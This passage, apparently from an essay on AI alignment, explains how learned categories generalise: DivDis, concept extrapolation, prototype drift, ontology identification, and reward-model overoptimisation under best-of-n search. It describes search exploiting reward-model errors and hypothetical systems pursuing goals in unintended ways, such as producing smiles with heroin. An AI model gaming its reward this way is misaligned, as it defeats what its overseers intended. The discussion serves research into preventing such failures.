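The learner asks two questions. Each question removes at least one reading, so a learner that starts with $|H|$ readings asks at most $|H| - 1$ questions.

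This can save a lot of work. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict which groups will fight. Ten customers can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign those two roles, so 89 questions are always enough.

The guarantee depends on the intended category being on the list. Suppose the teacher meant all the prime numbers. The learner would ask about 9, hear "no" and be left with "prime from 3 to 19". It would then reject 23 without asking and never discover its mistake. With yes-or-no labels, the learner asks only about cases that one reading includes and another excludes, so either reply leaves at least one reading on the list. To find the mistake, somebody would have to check cases on which all the readings agree.

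A short list of categories requires fewer questions but may leave out the intended one. Listing every possible category removes this risk, but the learner would then have to ask about all 93 remaining numbers. Choosing the list is therefore another form of inductive bias.

### Lions in the desert and huskies in the snow

Training a neural network normally produces one classifier, without a list of the other possible readings of the examples, and the engineers may not know which reading it has learned. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher and co-founder of the company Aligned AI, wanted systems to produce the alternatives themselves. Thomas and Eli describe the company's first test problem in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. All the training pictures of lions show them in the desert, and all the pictures of huskies show them in snow. A classifier can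 fit every label by looking at either the animal or the background. The training set has no picture that would separate the two readings, such as a lion in snow.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for problems of this kind, called DivDis. It needs labelled pictures and a second, unlabelled set from the setting where people will use the system. In the lion example, this second set would include some lions in snow and huskies in the desert. The method works as follows:

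1. Engineers train a network with shared early layers and two or more final classifiers, called *heads*. Every head has to fit the labelled pictures.
2. During the same training, the program penalises the heads if their answers on the unlabelled pictures depend on each other.
3. The program finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most and asks a person to label a few of them. It keeps the head that gets the most right.

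Training minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is a head, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms. The first term is the error on the labelled pictures. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads, which measures how much one head's answer to an unlabelled picture reveals about the other's. The third discourages a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same answer.

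Rewarding disagreement directly would work less well, because a head could give the opposite answer to its partner on every unlabelled picture even though both relied on the background. A penalty on mutual information discourages this. If two heads each answer "lion" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or never agree, and zero when they agree on exactly half the pictures. An animal classifier and a background classifier would agree on half if the unlabelled set mixed animals and backgrounds evenly.

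### How well the method works

Lee and colleagues used pictures of birds in one of their tests. In the labelled set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Each method trained two classifiers.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two networks trained independently, with extra labels to choose the better one | 36.0% |
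| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row shows that extra labels help little if neither candidate has learned the intended category. Independent networks tend to prefer the same simple features, so training several of them seldom produces a real alternative. When useful alternatives were available, few labels were needed. On a version of this task, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 such labels.

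In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The labelled pictures paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, and the intended category was the vehicle. Three other methods did no better than guessing on pictures with mixed pairings, while DivDis got over 75 percent right. One new label was enough to choose the better head. The researchers could also choose without a new label, because heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

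DivDis also helped when nobody had created the coincidence deliberately. It correctly classified 90.4 percent of tumour images from a hospital outside the labelled data, compared with 86.7 percent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

The results were less favourable on tasks where the coincidence was strong but the training set held some counterexamples. The table compares DivDis with JTT, a method that trains a single robust classifier. *Group labels* record both the intended category and the misleading feature for each picture. Engineers can use them to adjust a method's settings for the group on which it performs worst.

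| Method | Birds, settings chosen with group labels | Birds, without | Faces, settings chosen with group labels | Faces, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

All the figures are again for the worst group. People can provide group labels only if they already know which misleading feature to look for. If they do, JTT does much better on faces and slightly better on birds. If they don't, DivDis does better, although 55 percent on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing.

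### When revealing cases are rare

In these experiments, the unlabelled data contained many cases that separate the readings. Aligned AI's 2022 *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests what happens when there are few. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" written across them and other faces have "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word and the face conflict. A method has to produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions. If both classifiers learn the words, one gets everything right and the other gets half the expressions right, so they average 75 percent, and only higher scores count as progress.

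DivDis tends to work best when about half the unlabelled pictures conflict, because it penalises its heads for sharing information. If only 10 percent conflict, the correct word and expression classifiers agree on the other 90 percent, so they share about 0.53 bits of information. Training then pushes the heads away from the right pair of answers. Aligned AI reported a score of 92.5 percent at this conflict rate for its own method. This is encouraging for rarer cases, but the method is unpublished, and the company tested it on its own benchmark, which fixed the number of readings at two in advance.

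Readers also discussed winning easily by cropping the picture so that one classifier saw only the word and the other only the face. The company ruled this out because cropping uses the engineers' knowledge of the answer. One reader replied that in a product he would want engineers to build in what they knew. That is sensible when engineers know about the coincidence, but methods like these are mainly useful when nobody has noticed it.

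Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, show what a question to a person might look like. They recreated an old story about a tank detector that had learned the weather. Their labelled pictures showed tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and an ordinary classifier learned to sort them by brightness. Their program found a second way to interpret the labels and displayed the two pictures on which the interpretations disagreed most. A person could see from these that the first classifier was using brightness. The paper gives no technical details and only one example, so it shows how such a tool could help but not how often it would.

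### What asking costs

One question is enough in the lion example only if "a lion" and "a desert" are the only possible readings. The labels also fit "a lion in a desert" and "anything with either a lion or a desert". If a person labels a lion in snow as a lion, that rules out "a desert" and "a lion in a desert", but deciding between the other two readings requires a label for a husky in the desert. In general, if $m$ yes-or-no features always coincide in the labelled data, the labels cover two of their $2^m$ combinations. Separating all the readings requires a label for each of the remaining $2^m - 2$, which is 2 labels for two features, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten.

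In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong discusses a category of pictures that show one 0 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, since every curve of a digit is enough to identify it. Armstrong would use the unlabelled data to find which features matter. If those pictures often pair a 0 with a 1, the two digits vary independently, and the program can treat each as a unit. This greatly reduces the number of questions, but it makes the choice of unlabelled data as important as the choice of reference cases.

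A learner that must never be wrong can also need to ask a person a very large number of questions. Suppose a post breaks a rule only if it meets every condition on a list, and the learner has to work out which of $n$ possible conditions are on the list. If a post fails several conditions and a person says it is allowed, the learner knows only that at least one of them was required. Li and colleagues note that the number of questions can grow in proportion to $2^{n/2}$, which exceeds a million for 40 conditions. A learner that guesses "allowed" when it is unsure makes at most $n + 1$ mistakes, or 41 in this case. That many mistakes may be acceptable for a content filter, but even one could be too many for a system that controls something dangerous.

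The calculation also assumes that a person can give the right answer. When people disagree, the learner can at best estimate how many would say yes. It needs 185 independent answers about a single case to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, according to a formula that Li and colleagues use for a biased coin. If the share is about half, the learner can't use even an accurate estimate to decide the case.

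Sometimes people can't answer a system's question about which reading of a category they meant, because they never needed to separate the readings. Armstrong's example is temperature, a word that once covered both how hot something feels and what physicists now measure. It would have been pointless to ask which one people originally meant. They had to decide which to use for which purpose, and people answering a system's question may likewise be making a new decision about the category.

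A system that gets no answer may be able to satisfy both readings. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. Agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. An agent that kept both readings could collect the coin and then run to the right. But this works only if the readings are compatible. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested two readings of what someone wants from a bank balance that conflict after a certain date, when one still favours a high balance and the other favours a low one. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such a reversal unless there is evidence for it, and described combining readings as a placeholder for a fuller method.

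Thomas and Eli object that Armstrong's approach doesn't explain how to give a deep learning system the goal that people have chosen. Turner's test with the smiley face also left this question open. Engineers can keep the right head of a classifier, but if an agent's goals come from training, they would still have to train it to pursue the chosen goal and check that it does.

Finally, these methods never lead to a question about a difference that is missing from the unlabelled data. DivDis treats two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answers on every unlabelled picture. If that set contains no lions in snow, nothing in training separates the animal from the background, and nobody is asked about it. Molecular smiley faces would be missing from any ordinary collection of photographs. Cases that would reveal a difference may not exist yet. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman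 and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which doctors could define as the heart stopping until advances in medicine allowed patients to recover after their hearts had stopped.

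## Keeping the anchor when the model or its world changes

Reference cases can go out of date. One cause is further training, which changes the numbers a model uses to represent the same picture or sentence. Another is a change in how people describe the world, as when doctors began to distinguish a stopped heart from a dead brain. Stored examples work well against the effects of further training but help much less when people's descriptions change.

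### Storing examples instead of averages

Suppose a network represents each picture by a single number. Three reference pictures of dogs have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and three of cats have 7, 8 and 9, so the prototypes are 2 and 8. Engineers then train the network on new animals, which also raises the number for every dog and cat picture by 5. The network still separates dogs from cats as well as before, but the saved prototypes no longer match its numbers.

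| Situation | Dog prototype | Cat prototype | A new dog picture | Nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 8 | 3 | Dog |
| After it, with the saved prototypes | 2 | 8 | 8 | Cat |
| After it, with the reference pictures encoded again | 7 | 13 | 8 | Dog |

Researchers can run saved pictures through a new network to see what it produces, which they couldn't work out from a saved average alone. Similarly, they can refit a probe to the new network if they have the original cases, but not from the frozen probe alone.

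Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, used this to teach an image network 100 categories in batches, without keeping all the earlier pictures. When they took no precautions, the network ended up giving every picture a label from the latest batch, an extreme case of what researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Their method, iCaRL, keeps at most 2,000 pictures, which allows 200 per category after ten categories and 20 after a hundred. It has three parts:

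1. **Choosing exemplars.** The program averages the representations of all the pictures in a new category. It then picks pictures one at a time, always adding the one that brings the average of its picks closest to the category's average. From pictures with the numbers 1, 4, 5 and 10, which average 5, it would pick 5, then 4, then 10. When it needs space, it deletes the latest picks first, so the average of the remaining ones stays close to 5.
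2. **Replaying them.** The program mixes the exemplars into later training. It also records how the network scored the old categories before each update and trains the network to reproduce those scores.
3. **Recomputing the prototypes.** After each update, the program encodes the exemplars again and averages them. A new picture gets the label of the nearest average.

The table shows the original results as accuracy averaged over all training stages. Smaller batches mean more updates, so the representations have more chances to move.

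| New categories per batch | iCaRL | Same training, but using the network's own output | No stored pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 36.6% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The exemplars also represented the full categories well. With ten categories per batch, averaging every earlier picture rather than just the exemplars would have raised accuracy only from 64.1 to 64.5 percent.

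### The boundary can move while the cases stay put

Encoding the reference pictures again keeps those pictures in the right categories, but it may not keep the boundary where it was. Suppose the update raised the numbers for most dogs by 5 but moved pictures of puppies from 4 to 11, and the reference set has no puppies. The new boundary is 10, halfway between the prototypes at 7 and 13, so the program now classifies puppies as cats. A boundary at 11.5 would classify every picture correctly. Checking the reference pictures wouldn't expose the error, because any boundary between 8 and 12 classifies them correctly.

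Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained image networks on a sequence of tasks while replaying some of the old pictures. They then measured forgetting by each network's own answers and by fitting a new linear classifier to its representations of the old tasks. The new classifier did well even when they replayed only a small share of the old pictures, because the old categories remained separable. The network's own answers were much worse, and the gap closed only when they replayed nearly all the old data.

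Their explanation is that training squeezes the replayed pictures of each category into a tight cluster. Those pictures then no longer show how widely the rest of the category is spread, and many boundaries fit them perfectly. This is the problem of rival readings again, this time caused by the network's training. Fitting a new classifier doesn't solve it by itself, because that requires labelled pictures from the old tasks, which the engineers lack.

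### Correcting a prototype without its pictures

Sometimes engineers can't keep the pictures, for example because patients appear in them, so they have only the saved prototypes. *Prototype drift* is the distance between a saved prototype and the average that the current network would give for that category. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) notes that this drift biases the answers towards recently trained categories.

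One solution is to stop training the part of the network that produces the representations. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that saved prototypes have a stable meaning only while the coordinates stay fixed. This removes the drift, but the network must then represent every later category using features it learned before any of those categories appeared in training.

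The alternative is to estimate how the representations have moved. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) run each new picture through both the old network and the new one, and train a small network to convert the old representation into the new one. They then apply it to the saved prototypes. They also train a conversion in the opposite direction, and penalise the two conversions when applying one after the other doesn't recover the original representation.

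On 100 categories of small photographs, learned in ten batches, this method ended with 50.6 percent accuracy, compared with 46.8 percent for AdaGauss, the earlier method it builds on. Accuracy on earlier batches fell by an average of 13.5 points, compared with 16.7 for AdaGauss. Averaged over the stages, the new method's accuracy was 63.2 percent, close to the 64.1 percent that iCaRL reached with stored pictures in 2016, although the networks differ too much for a strict comparison.

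The program learns the conversion from pictures of the new categories but applies it to the old ones. If learning about trucks moves the representations of dogs in a way that can't be learned from pictures of trucks, the corrected prototype for dogs will be wrong. Xu and Krawczyk found that a simple linear conversion lowered final accuracy by about four points, which suggests that the representations of different kinds of pictures move differently.

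Drift matters less when a network starts with broad training. When networks pretrained on ImageNet learned 200 bird species in batches, the new method and AdaGauss lost almost the same accuracy on earlier batches (11.3 and 11.6 points). Xu and Krawczyk explain that engineers usually adjust such networks slowly, so the representations hardly change. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that pretrained networks kept old categories separable with very little replay. These results are reassuring for today's large models, which all start with broad training, but they come from pictures of objects and birds rather than from categories like "harm".

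### When the terms of description change

A prototype can stay almost the same while its category changes. *When Classes Evolve* (2026) tests networks on categories whose members change form over time. After the training sequence, the researchers recomputed the prototypes of the earliest forms and found them almost identical to the saved ones (a cosine similarity of 0.9982, where 1 means the same direction). The network still had to learn separately how a category's members change, because a stable record of the early form doesn't show what the later form looks like.

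The change can also affect the terms people use to describe every case, which Armstrong calls *model splintering*. One physical example in Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* is the step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation. Under the ideal gas law, pressure depends only on the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. Under the van der Waals equation, it also depends on the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, which differ from gas to gas.

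Suppose a safety system learned the category "overfilled tank" from cases described in the old terms, with a limit of 24 atmospheres. For one mole of gas in a one-litre tank at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres, so the tank counts as overfilled. The van der Waals equation gives about 25.2 atmospheres for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide, so the old description now covers both a tank that is over the limit and one that is under it.

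Armstrong breaks most changes of this kind into two steps. A *refinement* divides old situations into finer ones, here by adding the kind of gas. An *improvement* then uses the new features to make better predictions, here by replacing the formula. In this example, people can relabel the old cases without much argument, because the limit was always meant to stop tanks from bursting, and pressure still determines whether they burst.

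Moral categories are harder to keep anchored. Suppose the reference cases of "honour" come from a society in which honourable people kept their promises, had good reputations and avenged insults. People who no longer admire revenge have to decide what honour means without it, and they can't settle that by measurement. Armstrong points out that moral systems based on honour, guilt, law or religion reach many of the same conclusions from incompatible premises. If the reference cases are ones to which all these systems give the same label, they don't show which system the labels came from.

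Franklin and colleagues propose *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They regard nearly all concepts as bundles of features that usually occur together. For example, once medicine could restart hearts, people redefined death as the loss of brain function, and they may have to redefine it again if doctors learn to repair brains. A police system that still defined death as a stopped heart would arrest heart surgeons for killing patients whose hearts they stop during surgery.

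This is a sensible description of what people want, but as a method it leaves out the hardest step. Preserving "as much of its meaning as possible" requires knowing how much of the meaning each feature carries. Franklin and colleagues recommend retraining systems on new data while they are in use, but whoever labels that data must already have decided how the concept extends.

### Diamonds without carbon atoms

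*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, studies the problem using the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems to involve no disputed values. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. Suppose the AI system's model of the world has atoms as its basic objects and labels carbon as type 6. The programmers write a goal that counts type 6 objects bonded to exactly four other type 6 objects.

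The system then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it has the code 6. A person would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has a formula for it.

Without such a step, the system could behave strangely. If it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the nuclear experiments might be that a giant computer, itself made of such atoms, is feeding it simulated results. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside that computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in the real world.

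The example is deliberately artificial. A practical system would model aeroplanes as wings and engines, and use atoms only for chemistry. According to the article, such a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. If so, ordinary training could cause the same problem.

### Translating a goal between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to carry a goal across. Let $U(s)$ be the value of a state $s$ in the old model, and let $\phi(s \mid s')$ be the probability that a state $s'$ in the new model corresponds to $s$. The new state's value is then

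$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U(s)$$

To find $\phi$, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give a result close to the original model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations.

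De Blanc tested this on an agent that models its corridor as four cells and then learns that there are five. The agent can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The program matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor, and it matched the new middle cell about equally with the old second and third cells. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end. The table also shows De Blanc's translation applied to a different goal, standing in the old third cell.

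| Goal in the old corridor | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the first goal. With the second, the agent would go to the new fourth cell, which may be wrong. The old third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different places. The translation compares only the two models' predictions, so it can't be used to tell which of the two distances made the cell worth reaching.

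De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Even with unlimited computing power, the method would find the closest match for prediction, which may not be the closest match for what people wanted.

### What the reference cases contribute

Reference cases can be examined again, which gives them an advantage over a definition written in the old terms, just as a stored picture has an advantage over a stored average. A programmer who kept a real diamond, instead of the rule about objects of type 6, could examine it with the new physics and find nuclei with six protons.

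The stone still leaves some questions open. Natural carbon is almost entirely carbon-12, with about 1 percent carbon-13. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has eight neutrons and is radioactive, and ancient diamonds contain practically none of it. A collection of natural diamonds therefore fits both "six protons" and "six protons and at most seven neutrons". Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts depends on why somebody wanted diamonds. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who describe minds by their parts and abilities have to decide how to treat a mind that has only some of them, even if they know all the facts about it.

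Old medical records are in the same position. Each record can be translated into modern terms, but a stopped heart, a dead brain and no chance of recovery appear together in every recorded death. Because these three features are always present or absent together, six of their eight possible combinations have no label. Someone could fill such a gap in the lion and husky examples by photographing a lion in snow, but the missing medical cases did not exist when the records were made, and the people who labelled the records may no longer be alive to ask.

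Recorded reasons can help, as they do with precedents. If a doctor wrote "dead, because nothing can revive him," that reason implies that a patient whose heart stops for a minute during surgery is still alive. But the concepts in a reason can become unclear too. If a destroyed brain could someday be rebuilt, we would have to ask whether the person who woke up was the one who had died. More generally, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows mathematically that two models can agree on every observed case and still disagree on others, unless we assume some particular relation between observed and unobserved cases.

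### Finding an extension or choosing one

People also learn concepts such as "death" and "carbon" from limited cases, and de Blanc suggests studying how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. A person who learns that everything consists of atoms may wonder how love or free will fits in. But most people who learn some physics go on caring about their friends, so learning from a finite set of cases doesn't make it impossible to carry values over to a new picture of the world.

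This reply shows that a concept can be extended, but not that a machine would extend it as people do. People start with similar biases and correct one another. They also have the authority, which the machine lacks, to decide what a word will mean. Legislators and doctors were partly doing this when they adopted a new definition of death. A machine that reached a different definition from the same records would have made no logical error, but its users would still call it wrong.

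Whether there is a correct extension to find depends on the concept. For the gas tank, the purpose of the category and the facts about pressure settle the answer. For carbon-14, the answer depends on a purpose that the owner of the diamonds may be able to state. But in Armstrong's example, a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s could hold all three loyalties without having to rank them. When Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, the loyalties conflicted, and there may have been no earlier fact about which mattered most.

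Even then, some extensions are plainly wrong, and the old reference cases are enough to rule them out. For example, no reasonable definition of death includes people who are asleep. A system could use the cases to discard such extensions and ask people to choose among the rest. To do that, it has to notice that its old categories no longer determine the answer, and know whom to ask. *Ontology identification* points out that "programmer" is itself a category in the system's model. If the system learned that programmers are made of indivisible atoms, it would have to extend that concept correctly before it could ask for help with any other.

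## When a system searches for cases that fit the category

A content filter sorts posts that people have already written. Many AI systems also produce things, such as answers, plans or pictures, and use a learned category to choose among them. This is a harder test of the category, because a system that searches for the case with the highest score can find a rare mistake and choose it every time, while in a system that only sorts, the mistake does harm only when that kind of case turns up. The last step of the argument about smiling faces depended on this difference.

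### Choosing the top scorer

Suppose a program generates candidates, and 10 percent of them belong to the intended category. A classifier accepts all of these and wrongly accepts another 0.1 percent of all candidates. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 1,000 members of the category and 10 others. An accepted case picked at random is wrong about 1 percent of the time.

Now suppose the program outputs only the candidate with the highest score, and the wrongly accepted cases score higher than any true member. One of them among the $n$ candidates is then enough to cause a wrong choice, which happens with probability

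$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If a classifier labels 99.9 percent of candidates correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one is about 1 percent for 10 candidates, 10 percent for 100, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. The classifier's accuracy is the same in each case.

The assumption about scores matters a great deal. If the wrongly accepted cases scored lower than every true member, the program would choose one only when no candidate was a true member, and more search would make that rarer. A classifier's average accuracy doesn't show whether its wrongly accepted cases score that low. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of scores about half the time. Accuracy within that top 1 percent has little effect on an average over all candidates.

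### Searching against a reward model

Developers often use a *reward model* to score a language model's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. The comparisons are reference cases for the category of good answers. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and a program outputs the one with the highest score.

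Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as $n$ grows. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers, then trained other reward models on those labels. When they selected answers using one of these trained models, the gold score rose and then fell, while the trained model's own score kept rising. They call this *overoptimisation*.

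They measured the amount of search by its *KL divergence*, which is larger the more the selected answers differ from the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score is approximately

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

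Random errors in the scores could explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the trained model's score, but in the simplest models of such errors, the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

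It is less clear how common the fall is. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites a proof that the fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse only if answer quality drops at some point as scores increase. If scoring errors follow a bell curve, very high scores still indicate good answers, and more search keeps helping. If huge errors are somewhat more common than under a bell curve, the benefit of further search levels off. If they are much more common, the highest scores are a poor guide to quality, and the quality of the chosen answer eventually falls back to that of a random one. It can fall even lower if the errors are largest for bad answers.

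They then examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One of these reward models gave the best results when selecting from two answers, and results 6 percentage points worse when selecting from 32. For three others, selecting by score was always worse than picking at random, by up to 17 points with 32 answers.

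This is good evidence that overoptimisation does not always occur at ordinary levels of search. But 32 answers are too few to reveal a rare fault. In the example where 0.1 percent of candidates are wrongly accepted, a set of 32 would include such a candidate only 3 percent of the time.

More labels allow more search, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

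$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further search brings no more benefit and may do harm. In their experiments, they used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. That is 500 times as many labels, but it raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The formula fitted the results well, although for the smallest reward models plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. A large model again took the place of people.

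### Patterns that people do not use

Image networks have a similar weakness. An *adversarial image* is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet a network misclassifies it. To make one, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's score for a wrong category. The program searches among near-copies of one picture rather than among many separate candidates.

It would be natural to assume that the network is responding to meaningless noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

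1. They assigned each training picture a new category at random.
2. They altered the picture slightly so that a trained network put it in that category, and gave it the matching label. To a person, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog but might now have the label "cat".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network got 63.3 percent of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, every picture in a category was given the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 percent right. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, though people don't use them to recognise cats.

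A category based on such patterns is an alternative to the intended one that also works on ordinary photographs, so collecting more of them won't rule it out. A second network may not be a reliable check either, since it can learn the same patterns from the same data, and adversarial images made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mainly kept the patterns used by a network already trained to resist adversarial alterations. Networks trained on this set were much harder to fool.

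This explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial images that do not use predictive patterns, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. People can also sometimes predict the networks' answers. In a study described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them.

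### Accepting as little as possible

If search finds the cases that a category wrongly includes, one response is to narrow the category. Arbital calls the result a *conservative concept boundary*. In the number example, the narrower category was the odd numbers from 3 to 19.

In Arbital's *burrito problem*, people show a system five burritos and five other things, and want it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The system's category would be too narrow if it covered only the molecular arrangements of those five burritos, since the system could never make another one, and too broad if it covered anything that looks like a burrito.

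The category's boundary has to apply to the objects that caused the system's observations. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs, so no category of photographs can separate them, however narrow. The system needs a model of what is in the burrito, and the narrow category has to be defined in terms of that model.

*Conservative planning* extends the idea to methods. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a burrito with molecular machines, because that is closer to how people normally make burritos. If an unusual step seems much better, the system can ask a person to approve it. This resembles abstention, except that the system asks about its own plan instead of a case it has come across.

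An ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for wrong acceptances, which readers of Arbital's entry suggested, is not the same thing, because training can apply that penalty only to labeled cases. If no reference case is poisoned, a category that allows poison incurs no penalty.

### What a narrow boundary leaves open

Arbital itself raises the most serious objection, that a powerful search will also look for gaps in the definition of "conservative". Suppose a narrower boundary in the earlier example cuts wrong acceptances from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. If the wrongly accepted cases still have the highest scores, the chance of a wrong choice among 1,000 candidates falls from 63 to 10 percent. With 10,000 candidates, it is 63 percent again. The narrower boundary allows ten times as much search at the same risk, but it doesn't remove the problem.

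Arbital suggests treating a case as unusual if it is the only one within the boundary that has some special property the system is searching for. This could be awkward to define, because anything a system deliberately chooses is special in that respect.

Staying close to familiar methods doesn't guarantee a good result either. In an example from Arbital, a conservative system whose goal is smiles on real human faces produces them with existing drugs such as heroin. The same caution would stop it from inventing a better medicine.

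Whether a category is narrow also depends on how the system represents cases. If it represents burritos by the weight of their ingredients, a burrito containing a fatal dose of botulinum toxin, which weighs less than a milligram, is almost identical to a safe one, while a safe burrito with extra beans is much further away. A boundary narrow enough to exclude the burrito with extra beans could still include the poisoned one.

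Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a related idea on language models. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. If the network predicts badly for a new answer, that answer is probably unfamiliar. The program therefore selects answers by

$$\hat r - \lambda\,\lVert P - T\rVert^2$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $T$ its representation of the answer, $P$ the network's prediction and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The table shows the best accuracy for any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

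| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests, even though the small network had learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. But on the other two tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so the gain there came from avoiding a bad reward model. The study also used only one small language model to write the answers.

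The researchers also tried measuring familiarity with the representation of a random, untrained network. Avoiding unfamiliar answers was much less useful with this measure. On GSM8K with 512 answers, the best accuracy was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent using the reward model's representation.

### What the system is trying to predict

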